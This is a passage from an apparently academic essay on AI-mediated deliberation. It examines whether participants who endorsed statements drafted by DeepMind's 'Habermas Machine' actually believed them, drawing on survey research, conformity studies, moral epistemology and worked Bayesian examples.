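Participants endorsed group statements far more often than they changed their position ratings. Many, like Omar, probably endorsed statements because they expressed what he and others already believed. But people also endorse statements for reasons that have little to do with belief. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied several of these reasons since the 1940s, and the 2024 procedure guards against some much better than others.

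### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the question. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias and have offered three main explanations. It may be a lasting personality trait, deference to an interviewer of higher status, or a default response when people don't know what to think.

The usual test for a habit of agreeing is to write two versions of a question with opposite meanings and give each to a random half of the sample. If 60% agree that a claim is true, about 60% should also disagree that it is false. A 2023 study by the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts did this for 53 questions in the United States and China. On all but one, the original claim seemed more popular when people had to say "agree" to support it.

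Most of the questions were about rumours and facts, but a few were closer to morality. In the American sample, 80% agreed that candidates for president should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the reverse statement, that they need not accept one.

Hill and Roberts correct for the bias by assuming that it is equally strong in both versions. If $s$ is the true level of support and $\delta$ is the effect of the habit, then:

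$$\text{support when "agree" favours the claim} = s + \delta$$

$$\text{support when "disagree" favours the claim} = s - \delta$$

The average of the two figures is $s$, here 66%, and half the gap between them is $\delta$, here 14 points. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since "should" and "need not" are not exact opposites. But among the 35 questions the researchers could negate exactly, the bias was if anything slightly larger.

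The size of acquiescence bias depends heavily on who is answering. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of Hill and Roberts's experiment with more than 5,000 Americans. On the online platform that Hill and Roberts had used, the average gap between the two versions was about 12 points, close to the 15 in the original data. On a better-run panel, it was about 5 points. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and warn that attention checks alone don't solve the problem.

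The 2024 procedure invites this habit because participants mainly rated whether they personally agreed with a statement, and nobody had to rate both a statement and its opposite. The statements were also long and usually made several claims, so a participant who was unsure about one of them might have settled for "somewhat agree". But participants had just spent five minutes writing their own view, so they were less likely than most survey respondents to have no opinion.

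If the American figures applied here, the habit would add two to seven percentage points (half of each gap) to the share of people who agreed with a statement, which would not explain most of a high endorsement rate. But the figures are only a rough guide, because people may be more likely to agree out of habit with a reasonable compromise than with a strange rumour about a politician.

The position ratings are less vulnerable to a habit of agreeing. Each person rated the same claim twice, so a steady habit would raise both ratings equally and could not produce a change. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the claim was also worded either affirmatively or negatively, as in "Voting should not be compulsory". The habit would therefore not always have favoured the same side.

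### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants may also guess what researchers hope to show and answer in ways that support it. Researchers call the resulting distortions demand effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, describes them as a misguided attempt to please the experimenter. In the DeepMind sessions, the hoped-for answer was easy to guess because a system proposed a shared statement for the group and then asked people whether they agreed with it.

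De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, tested how much participants could change their answers to suit researchers. They told some participants that they expected high responses and others that they expected low ones, then compared the answers. If answers change only slightly when researchers state what they expect, they should change less when participants have to guess.

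Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about a fifth of a point. Participants changed their responses much more when the researchers asked for a particular response as a favour.

The World Bank blog post about the study, *More experimenter demand effects*, notes that the tasks measured attitudes to time, risk and uncertainty. Most of the 19,000 participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They may have had firmer preferences about money than people have about a revised group statement on prisons.

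Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants in political science studies give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. Telling them did not change the results. Even participants who were paid to answer as the researchers hoped did not consistently do so.

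A less reassuring explanation is that participants failed to help the researchers because they weren't reading closely enough to know how. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the political scientist Gaurav Sood's argument that online surveys contain a great deal of noise. If participants were inattentive, weak demand effects would be little reason to trust the ratings, since people who don't read closely may be the very people who agree out of habit.

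Mummolo and Peterson also studied differences between experimental conditions. A general eagerness to be helpful would not affect those differences, but it could still inflate the share of people who agreed with a statement.

### Going along with the group

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity in the 1950s. A student sat with several others and said which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. In his 1956 report on 123 students, participants gave that wrong answer too in 37% of those rounds, while people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group.

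Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those who had gone along thought the majority must be right. Others had known the majority was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. The psychologist Leon Festinger had already distinguished "public compliance" from "private acceptance", by which he meant coming to hold the group's view oneself. This is closer to what L. Jonathan Cohen calls belief.

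In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that could produce these results. People under normative influence conform to win approval or avoid disapproval, while those under informational influence treat other people's answers as evidence about what is true.

Privacy mainly weakens normative influence. When Asch let participants write their answers privately after hearing everyone else's, they went along with the group about a third as often as when they answered aloud. The DeepMind procedure was even more private, since participants never met, rated each text alone, and dealt with an AI mediator instead of a person who might form an opinion of them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* lists this privacy as an advantage because people may be more open about their true feelings when nobody will judge them.

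Informational influence can operate in private. Someone with no firm view on prisons may read the group's text and conclude that four strangers probably thought of something she missed. If so, she has changed her mind, but because of other people's confidence rather than any particular argument.

Asch also found that people yielded only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. A group statement that records a dissenting view might help a lone dissenter in a similar way, by showing that the view is respectable. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions had extra weight in the revised statements. This should have made it easier for people in the minority to keep their positions, though it also gave them more to agree with.

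In surveys after the discussions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, so it is unlikely that many endorsed statements with the discomfort that some of Asch's students described. The surveys are weaker evidence against influence that people don't notice. Asch reported that students who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. A participant may also feel some pull towards the group but not mind it, and so not report it as unwanted.

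Participants also usually felt that they had affected the outcome, which suggests a different motive. People who think they helped shape a text have a reason to stand by it even where it departs from their own view. Daniel, who endorsed the assisted dying statement because everyone had an equal say, would probably also have felt that he had influenced it. The researchers' separate test ruled out effort alone as the reason people preferred revised statements, but it could not rule out satisfaction at having influenced them.

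### Texts that seem to fit everyone

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same character sketch, presented as if it were based on each student's own results. He had assembled it largely from an astrology book, and it included, for example, the claim that the reader was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

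Some statements are true of almost everyone but seem personal because readers connect them to their own memories. People are more easily impressed by a text if they think someone wrote it for them. In 1974, the psychologist C. R. Snyder showed that people found a general horoscope more accurate when they thought it was based on their exact date of birth.

Participants in the DeepMind study had a similar reason to expect a good fit, since the machine was given what they wrote. Suppose its statement for Amir's group was "voting matters, and any policy on turnout should treat citizens fairly". Amir might take this as support for fines for not voting, because he thinks it is unfair that some people leave voting to others, while Carl might take it as opposition, because he thinks fines fall hardest on the poor.

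Forer's students believed the sketch, and Amir and Carl would believe the statement. The Forer effect therefore doesn't produce endorsement without belief, but it can lead people to endorse the same statement while believing different things. Amir and Carl would be in the same position as Tom and Grace, who agreed that doctors may help "a dying person" but differed about who was dying.

The Forer effect probably doesn't explain much of the endorsement in these studies. A character sketch is flattering and has no opponents, whereas a statement about fines must take a side, set conditions or visibly avoid the question. Dong and colleagues also found that the more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings, when a strong Forer effect should have produced more.

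The 2022 study by Bakker and colleagues also counts against the idea that people endorse a statement because they expect it to fit them. Participants agreed less with a statement when their own opinion had secretly been left out, although they had as much reason as everyone else to expect a personal fit.

### Trusting a machine to be neutral

In a 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worried that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood it. According to MINT Lab, Cohen and Kugelberg were referring to design choices such as how the system ranks statements and how its developers tuned the model.

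A participant who thought the machine only finds what everybody has in common might reconsider an endorsement after learning that the voting rule lets three members of a group of five outvote the other two.

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Sætra cites research suggesting that people judge the actions of humans and machines by different moral standards. He calls for studies of whether people would rate identical statements differently depending on whether they thought a human or a machine wrote them.

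If a human mediator proposes that the government should spend money on raising voter turnout rather than fine people who don't vote, group members may wonder about the mediator's own politics. They are less likely to wonder about a program's, although its developers chose the training data and the voting rule. Endorsement that rests on this kind of trust is a form of ratification, and it depends on a belief about the process that may be false.

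The machine's designers respond to some of these criticisms in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, which grants Sætra's point that digital deliberation may struggle to build trust and empathy between people. On attitudes to the machine itself, the essay is more concerned with the opposite problem, "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's results even when those results are better than a human's. It proposes explaining how the system works and letting participants see, and perhaps correct, its predictions of their preferences. These measures would also help with Cohen and Kugelberg's concern, because participants would better understand what they were trusting.

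A German experiment supports the designers' worry. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) gave 1,850 people six short descriptions each of tasks involved in running a public deliberation. They randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

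| Measure | Effect of attributing the task to AI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Expected quality of the deliberation | −0.29 | −0.22 |

These effects are small but clear. People were especially doubtful about using AI to summarise discussions and combine opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine does. They were about as happy for AI to check facts as for humans to do it. People who thought AI brings large benefits to society or carries few risks showed little or no aversion.

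This seems to make it less likely that Tessler and colleagues' participants were in awe of the machine, but the Germans only read descriptions. Someone might dislike the idea of a machine summarising opinions and still be impressed by a summary that includes her own.

Endorsement also depends on who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that experiments often require or pay people to participate, whereas real deliberations depend on volunteers. If people who distrust AI stay away, those who remain will be the most inclined to see it as neutral. The sceptics' absence could help make endorsement higher in a public deliberation run by AI than it was in the 2024 study.

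### When endorsement turns into belief

Research on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their answer, suggests that a person who endorses a statement without believing it can come to believe it.

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral claims on a paper survey. The researchers then used a trick clipboard to reverse the wording of two claims while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to read out and explain some of their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

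Strandberg and colleagues tested in 2018 whether such changes last. They altered people's answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Participants' later answers moved towards the false ones, and the shift was still present after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the altered answer. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

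One explanation is that people work out their attitudes partly from what they seem to have said, and that having to defend an answer then gives them reasons to hold it.

Someone can endorse a statement out of acquiescence and come to believe it later. Suppose Priya is tired and clicks "agree" on a statement about assisted dying without considering it. When a colleague asks her the next day what she thinks, she remembers having agreed, says that strong safeguards would protect vulnerable people, and finds the argument rather good. A week later she supports assisted dying in conversations unrelated to the study. Whether a researcher finds her careless or persuaded depends on when they question her, and either finding would be accurate at the time.

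This makes acquiescence harder to distinguish from belief change, because a lasting change of view doesn't prove that the statement's reasons persuaded anyone. Priya found her reasons after she had agreed. If the statement had opposed assisted dying, she might have ended the week on the other side, with equally good arguments. Her belief could still form part of a genuine moral agreement, since that depends on what people now believe rather than how they came to believe it. But her belief isn't evidence that the group weighed the arguments and reached a conclusion.

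The DeepMind procedure encourages this process only weakly. The Swedish researchers deceived people about their own answers, whereas participants in the British study knew that the machine had written the group's text. In the 2022 version, they could also see their own paragraph while they rated the group's. For the critique, participants were then asked to comment on the statement's faults, which is nearly the opposite of defending it.

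A participant would have rated several texts on the same question before being asked for her position again. If she had said "agree" to most of them, she might reasonably have inferred that she agreed with the position they shared. This is another possible explanation for Tessler and colleagues' finding that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the rest of their group. They may have endorsed the text first, for whatever reason, and then brought their position into line with it.

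### Which explanations fit best?

If participants in these studies endorsed statements they didn't believe, the most likely reason is a habit of agreeing. The wording of the main question encouraged this habit, most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and researchers could not detect it from the ratings. The American experiments suggest that it would raise endorsement by only a few percentage points.

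Another possible reason is informational influence, where people treat the group's opinion as evidence of what is right. The procedure presented each text as the group's opinion, and ratings drifted towards the initial majority. But this influence can also lead to real belief, so it better explains why someone might agree without being convinced by the arguments than why they might agree without any belief at all.

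Trust in the machine's neutrality is harder to assess, because Tessler and colleagues did not vary what participants knew about who wrote the statements. It is a plausible reason for people who already think well of AI. But the German results suggest that many others would start with a prejudice against AI, so this trust probably explains less than the first two reasons.

The Forer effect is a less likely cause because ambiguous statements did worse and people agreed more when the model had read their opinions. Demand effects may have raised ratings in general, but experimenters have had trouble producing large ones without explicitly asking participants to respond a certain way. Fear of standing out is the least likely cause because group members couldn't see each other's answers.

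## When does it matter whether endorsement reflects belief?

Some people endorse statements they don't believe, and how much this matters depends on how the statement is used. The group may use it to act together. A government may cite it to show that a decision has democratic backing. An outsider may treat it as evidence of what people believe, or even of what is morally right.

### Acting together

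Tessler and colleagues argue that people have to agree before they can act collectively, and that many groups have to agree on a written text. Their examples include contracts, diplomatic negotiations, constitutional conventions and jury deliberations. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, the researchers measured consensus because they saw common ground as "a precursor to collective action".

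Contracts are the best example of agreements that people can endorse without believing the terms are right. Suppose a bakery and a flour mill agree on 60 days' notice for any price change. The bakery thinks 90 days would be fair and the mill thinks 30, but this doesn't matter as long as both keep to the agreement. Many agreements between neighbours or colleagues are similar. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that some of the most practical uses of AI mediation may be in university governance, school boards and neighbourhood associations. It also suggests that AI might handle only the first phase of negotiations between political parties or states.

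The parties to a contract do need to understand its words in the same way. *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864) concerned a sale of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they meant the first, but the seller sent the cotton on the second. The English judges found for the buyers, and lawyers now cite the case to show that there may be no contract when the parties attach different meanings to a term. Tom and Grace, who agreed that doctors may help "a dying person" but disagreed about who counted as dying, would have the same problem if they had to run a clinic together.

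Juries fit the designers' list less well. Jurors are supposed to decide whether the evidence proves the defendant guilty. If they go along with a conviction because they want to go home, they have failed at that task, even if all twelve agree to convict.

Agreements also have to survive changes in circumstances. A company that regrets signing a contract still has a reason to keep it, because courts can enforce it. A group statement usually has no such backing. Suppose the residents of a street endorse closing it to cars on Saturdays. Some believe that children's play matters more than drivers' convenience, while others accept the closure to end a quarrel. If a bus diversion then causes a new quarrel, only the second group loses its reason for supporting the closure.

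Belief isn't always more durable. A resident who supports the closure because she thinks it prevents accidents should reconsider if the number of accidents doesn't fall, but her neighbour, who accepts it because the residents held a fair vote, has no reason to change his mind. People also don't always act on their moral beliefs. Habermas (1998) wrote that there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action", because a morality separated from people's ideas of a good life gives them weaker motives to obey it.

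The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 shows that people can keep to an agreement for a long time while disagreeing about the central question. In a referendum, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved it, although unionists still wanted to remain in the United Kingdom and nationalists still wanted a united Ireland. The agreement left that choice to a future majority. The power-sharing government it created has collapsed several times, sometimes for years, but violence on the earlier scale has not returned. But the agreement had the support of institutions and two governments, which few group statements would have.

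The DeepMind experiments provide little evidence about whether agreement lasts, because participants did not have to act on a statement or live with its consequences. In their essay, the designers ask whether people would deliberate in good faith if they had real political stakes. They also leave open whether a policy can last without trust between the people who agreed to it, trust that private mediation does little to build.

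### Giving a decision democratic authority

A decision is democratically legitimate if the people who must live with it have good reason to accept that it was properly made, even when they disagree with it. Voters whose party loses an election can accept the result without believing that the winners are right, so legitimacy does not require shared belief. The views of several critics of the Habermas Machine imply that shared belief would not be enough either, because legitimacy also depends on how people reach a decision.

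Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can help people deliberate, but questions the nature of the agreement that a consensus generator produces. He also raises concerns about its moral inclusivity and implicit rationality, and about how such systems might affect people's practical autonomy. Habermas's discourse ethics helps explain the concern about agreement. It holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion, where each person accepts or rejects it based on the reasons for and against it. Someone who clicks "agree" because the process seemed fair has not accepted the statement on that basis.

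*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots do not qualify as participants in such a discussion because they adapt to what people tell them but do not reflect on their own norms and revise them, as Habermas's theory requires. On this view, a chatbot that withdraws a proposal after criticism has adjusted its output without being convinced of anything.

The designers' best reply is that their aim is more modest. Their essay describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, refine, and approve or reject. A text used only to start a negotiation doesn't need the kind of consensus Habermas described. This is a good answer as long as nobody later presents the text as the group's considered moral judgment.

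In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, the political scientist Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that the machine overvalues agreement by treating a discussion that ends without it as a failure. He reads Habermas as saying that people should enter a discussion open to agreement but need not reach it. In 2022, Habermas even called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, a deliberation can be worthwhile when it shows that the parties' positions are irreconcilable, and any agreement they do reach must stay open to challenge.

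The designers reply that a statement can also record where a group disagrees. They say this could clarify what is in dispute before a vote or negotiation, and they call it "economization on disagreements," a phrase from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Both sides are partly right. The 2024 procedure always returned a winning text, even if members disliked every candidate, but the ratings could still show that a group had not fully agreed, as they did for most of the divided groups in the 2022 study.

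Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. He thinks deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and searches for a text that satisfies them. He argues that when participants change their positions, they do so because of a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept, not because they exchanged arguments.

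This last claim goes too far, because participants did give reasons in their paragraphs and critiques, and the statements passed some of those reasons on. But participants couldn't discuss those reasons with each other directly. If Carl opposes fines for non-voters because they would hurt the poor most, Amir could suggest in a conversation that people on low incomes should be exempt. Carl would then have to say whether that answered his objection. In the machine's procedure, Amir's suggestion would reach Carl only if Amir wrote it down and the machine included it in the next statement.

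The designers reply that private mediation could include far more people than a meeting in person. A public decision may affect millions of people, and a discussion among a few dozen citizens gives the rest no voice. Palomo Hernández argues that adding more people who write and vote alone does not solve this problem, and that the procedure also leaves out the organisations that connect a small deliberation to wider public debate.

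Better evidence of belief would not answer these objections. Even if all five members of a group sincerely came to believe their statement, they still would not have had to justify it to one another.

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Wichers objects that the designers built the machine to produce agreement and then measured its success by agreement. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty and equality conflict in ways discussion cannot resolve. If so, democracy has to manage disagreement rather than end it. It lets people who lose a decision keep their rights and try to reverse the decision later. Wichers argues that people on the losing side of an algorithm have no comparable standing.

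Her charge of circularity applies to endorsement, which the designers trained the machine to maximise. It is less convincing for the position ratings, which they did not use in training, so the fall in division was a separate finding. But Tessler and colleagues still had to assume that less division is an improvement, and sometimes it isn't. Five people might all support "fair taxes" until they discuss who should pay more. If they then split three to two, they are more divided but understand their disagreement better.

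Wichers would rather use AI to map disagreements and leave the decisions to people. Her main example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions before the 2026 lower house election. The party noticed that a significant minority doubted that cutting the consumption tax was wise, chose to represent them, and won 11 seats. The chatbot didn't try to find a position that everyone could endorse, and voters could reject the party's choice.

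The designers could accept much of this, since a list of disagreements is one of the outputs they propose. They would still disagree with Wichers about whether a system should seek agreement by default, and she would object that its developers had decided this before anyone took part.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a design that would give dissenters more power. Each draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any unresolved value conflict. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, normally up to three times per round. People would have to ratify the final text and could veto it. Predicted endorsement would be only one of four measures for choosing a draft. The other three would reward drafts for covering the main opinions and the minority ones, and penalise them for leaving out important criticisms. The paper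 offers this design as a blueprint for others to test.

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, criticizes most AI-assisted civic platforms as an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys rather than deliberation. A survey can still be useful to a government, provided it accurately reports what people think. The difference between endorsing a statement and believing it matters a great deal for that use.

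### From an endorsement to a belief

Suppose a health minister wants to know how many people believe doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives. She reads that most participants in a study endorsed a statement saying so. What she can infer from this depends on how readily people endorse the statement without believing it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this precise. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

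$$\text{odds of belief after an endorsement} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{believe})}{P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{do not believe})}$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 participants, 40 believe the claim, and 90% of those 40 endorse the statement. The table compares two invented rates of endorsement among the other 60.

| | If 60% of non-believers endorse | If 20% of non-believers endorse |
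|---|---|---|
| Endorsements from the 40 believers | 36 | 36 |
| Endorsements from the 60 non-believers | 36 | 12 |
| Total endorsements | 72 | 48 |
| Effect of one endorsement on the odds of belief | × 1.5 | × 4.5 |
| Share of endorsers who believe the claim | 50% | 75% |

Each endorsement of the statement with 72 endorsements is weaker evidence of belief, even though that statement looks more successful. If non-believers endorsed as often as believers did, an endorsement would be no evidence of belief.

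Unanimity is weaker evidence of belief than the minister might expect. If five endorsers were chosen at random from a large population with these rates, the chance that all five believe the claim would be about 3% in the first case ($0.5^5$) and 24% in the second ($0.75^5$). Members of real groups influence one another, so the actual chances would differ, but a group could still endorse the claim unanimously when several members did not believe it.

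### From a belief to what is right

The minister might also ask whether the claim is right. Anyone who consults the public for moral guidance presumably thinks that people's judgments are some guide to what is right, though philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging a moral claim correctly, whether the claim is right or wrong. Learning that one person sincerely believes the claim then multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

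An endorsement is weaker evidence, because the person may not believe the claim. With the first pair of endorsement rates, the probability that someone endorses the statement is:

$$\text{if the claim is right: } \; 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$$

$$\text{if the claim is wrong: } \; 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.72$$

One endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is right by only 0.78/0.72, or about 1.08. Even if five people endorsed the statement independently, their endorsements together would provide only about as much evidence as knowing that one person believes the claim. If only 20% of non-believers endorsed, one endorsement would multiply the odds by about 1.29.

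Now suppose the minister knows that all five people sincerely believe the claim. If they judged it independently, their agreement multiplies the odds by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, raising an even chance that the claim is right to 88%. The Marquis de Condorcet used similar reasoning in 1785 to show that a majority of voters becomes more reliable as their number grows, if each is right more often than not. But this reasoning holds only if one person's mistake does not make the others more likely to share it.

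Five people who have read the same machine-written text may not meet this condition. If the text leaves out the best objection to assisted dying, all five may overlook it. Let $c$ be the chance that all five simply follow the text, and suppose that the text, like each person, is right 60% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. Their unanimous belief then multiplies the odds by:

$$\frac{0.6c + 0.6^5(1-c)}{0.4c + 0.4^5(1-c)}$$

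| Chance that all five follow the text | Effect on the odds that the claim is right | Result, starting from an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 7.6 | 88% |
| 10% | × 2.6 | 73% |
| 50% | × 1.7 | 62% |
| 100% | × 1.5 | 60% |

When five people all believe a claim in an AI-drafted statement, even a one-in-ten chance that they all followed the text removes most of the value of their agreement as evidence that the claim is right. Five people judging independently would all believe a right claim only about 8% of the time, so when all five do believe it, a shared source is a likely explanation. This is true even if all five are sincere.

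A shared text could also improve people's judgment by drawing their attention to arguments they had missed. But if all five followed it, the text would have to be right 88% of the time for their agreement to be as informative as that of five independent people. A text that always matched the majority of five independent opinions would be right only 68% of the time. Its evidence would also come from opinions the participants wrote before they saw any statement, so an observer who counted those opinions and then added the endorsements would count some of the same evidence twice.

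Experiments on factual questions suggest that how influence spreads affects a group's accuracy. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that groups' average estimates improved when everyone had equal influence. When one central person influenced everyone else, the result depended on whether that person's estimate was good. A statement that every member reads is similarly central, although moral questions have no known answers to check it against.

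Agreement between separate groups should be better evidence than agreement within one group, but the advantage is smaller if the same AI system wrote all their statements, as it did in the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held. The shifts in opinion there would be more persuasive if groups with different AI systems or human mediators had moved in the same direction.

### Taking someone else's word on a moral question

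A person may have reason not to adopt a moral claim on trust, even with good evidence that it is right. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which involves grasping why it is wrong and being able to explain this in her own words and apply similar reasons to new cases. Hills thinks people need such understanding to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. She therefore argues that we usually have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions. She does not object to asking for advice, where we consider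 what someone tells us and then judge for ourselves.

The discussion persuaded Helen to support assisted dying. She treated the group's statement as advice and followed its argument about safeguards, so she could ask whether the same argument covers a patient with dementia. Someone who deferred to the group, adopting the statement because four other people seemed to agree with it, would also sincerely believe it but might have no idea how to apply it to a new case like dementia.

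In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), David Enoch replies to opponents of deference that our moral mistakes can harm other people. If someone else is more likely to be right about whether a war is just, and following their judgment would reduce the risk of doing wrong, he argues that we should sometimes follow it. Insisting on our own judgment for the sake of our moral understanding would expose others to that extra risk. Enoch accepts that a person who defers may lack something valuable, but thinks avoiding serious wrongs can matter more.

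Enoch's argument applies only when we have good reason to think someone else is more reliable than we are. The minister would struggle to establish this from an endorsement rate, because endorsements are weak evidence of belief and the people who gave them had read the same text. So even if Enoch is right about deference in general, she should probably treat the statement as Hills recommends treating advice, by examining its arguments and looking for objections it omits.

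### Two ways to misreport agreement

In the first invented example, a newspaper could report that 72% of people believe doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives, when the true figure is 40%.

Descriptions of the DeepMind study already make this kind of mistake more likely. One summary of the article by Tessler and colleagues refers to AI's "potential to unify deeply divided groups", and the article's abstract describes participants as "converging on a shared perspective". Groups became only slightly less divided. A government that read only the summaries might conclude that AI mediation had settled a moral question, and use the result to end a debate that many participants would have wanted to continue.

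The 72 endorsements still matter, even though only half came from people who believed the statement. If Parliament wants to know whether people could live with a law on assisted dying, the 36 who endorsed the statement without believing it may be as important as the 36 who believed it. Some of them may have clicked "agree" without thinking, but others, like Ruth, may have decided that they could work with the text despite their moral objections. The Good Friday Agreement was a real agreement too, although the parties to it did not share the same convictions.

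## What can be learned by changing the statement or the question?

In the invented group of 100 people, 72 endorsed the statement on assisted dying, but only 36 of those believed it, and nobody could tell from the ratings which 36. Researchers could identify some of the believers by changing the text people rate or the question they answer about it, because people who endorse a text for different reasons should react differently to the change. Each of the tests below fits into a single session, so none can show whether a view lasts.

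### A text written for another group

A mismatched statement is one the machine wrote for a different group discussing the same question. Participants already rate several candidate texts in each round, so one of these could be a mismatched statement. Suppose 80% of people endorse their own group's text and 62% endorse the mismatched one. The 18-point difference comes from something specific to the group's own text, and 62% is roughly what any plausible text on the question would get.

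A group's own text might do better because it fits the members' opinions, or because they know it came from their own discussion. Researchers can separate the two by also varying what they tell people about the text's origin. These numbers are invented:

| Share who endorse | Told "written for your group" | Told "written for another group" |
|---|---|---|
| Own group's text | 80% | 74% |
| Mismatched statement | 62% | 55% |

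Changing the text lowers ratings by 18 or 19 points, and changing the description lowers them by 6 or 7. Daniel endorsed the assisted dying statement because everyone in his group had an equal say, so his rating should change with the description. Omar liked the statement because it put his own view well, so his rating should change with the text. Priya clicks "agree" to finish sooner, so neither change should affect her rating. Ruth wants a text that will get people talking about safeguards, so her rating depends on whether the other group's text does that.

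With 40 groups of five in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about plus or minus 11 points. That is small enough to detect the effect of the text but not the effect of the description.

Treating the 55% as empty endorsement would be a mistake, because people can sincerely agree with a text that wasn't tailored to them. For example, two groups discussing compulsory voting may both conclude that the government should raise turnout without fines, and a member of one group can then believe what the other group's text says. The subtraction measures only how much tailoring adds to endorsement.

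A more informative group would be people whose position rating put them on the opposite side from the mismatched text. If 40% of them endorsed it anyway, that would be a rough estimate of how often people endorse a claim they don't believe, which is the figure the health minister needed. The text might have persuaded some of them, so the researchers should ask for their position again afterwards.

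None of the AI mediation studies described so far included a full test of this kind. The nearest is a 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues. They secretly left out some members' opinions and found that those members agreed slightly less with the resulting text. But the text still drew on three or four opinions from their own group, so they might agree even less with a statement written for strangers.

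*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a finer version, in which the system rewrites a clause without one person's contribution to see how much the wording depended on it. Researchers could then check whether the person whose opinion shaped a clause was also especially keen on that clause.

Telling people that a stranger's text came from their own group is deception, which an ethics committee might reject. Researchers could instead warn everyone at the start that some texts come from other groups, without saying which.

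### The same text under another name

Researchers could run the comparison that Sætra called for in CACM by telling half the groups that a trained mediator wrote their statement and the other half that an AI did, without changing the statements themselves. Endorsement that depends on trust in the machine's neutrality should fall when people think a human wrote the text. Daniel's rating might therefore change, while Omar's and Priya's should stay the same.

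The best evidence on such labels comes from research on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one).

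*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations with a persuasive chatbot. Labeling the chatbot as an AI raised or lowered the chatbot's effect on people's attitudes by less than 3.7 points out of 100, although 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it.

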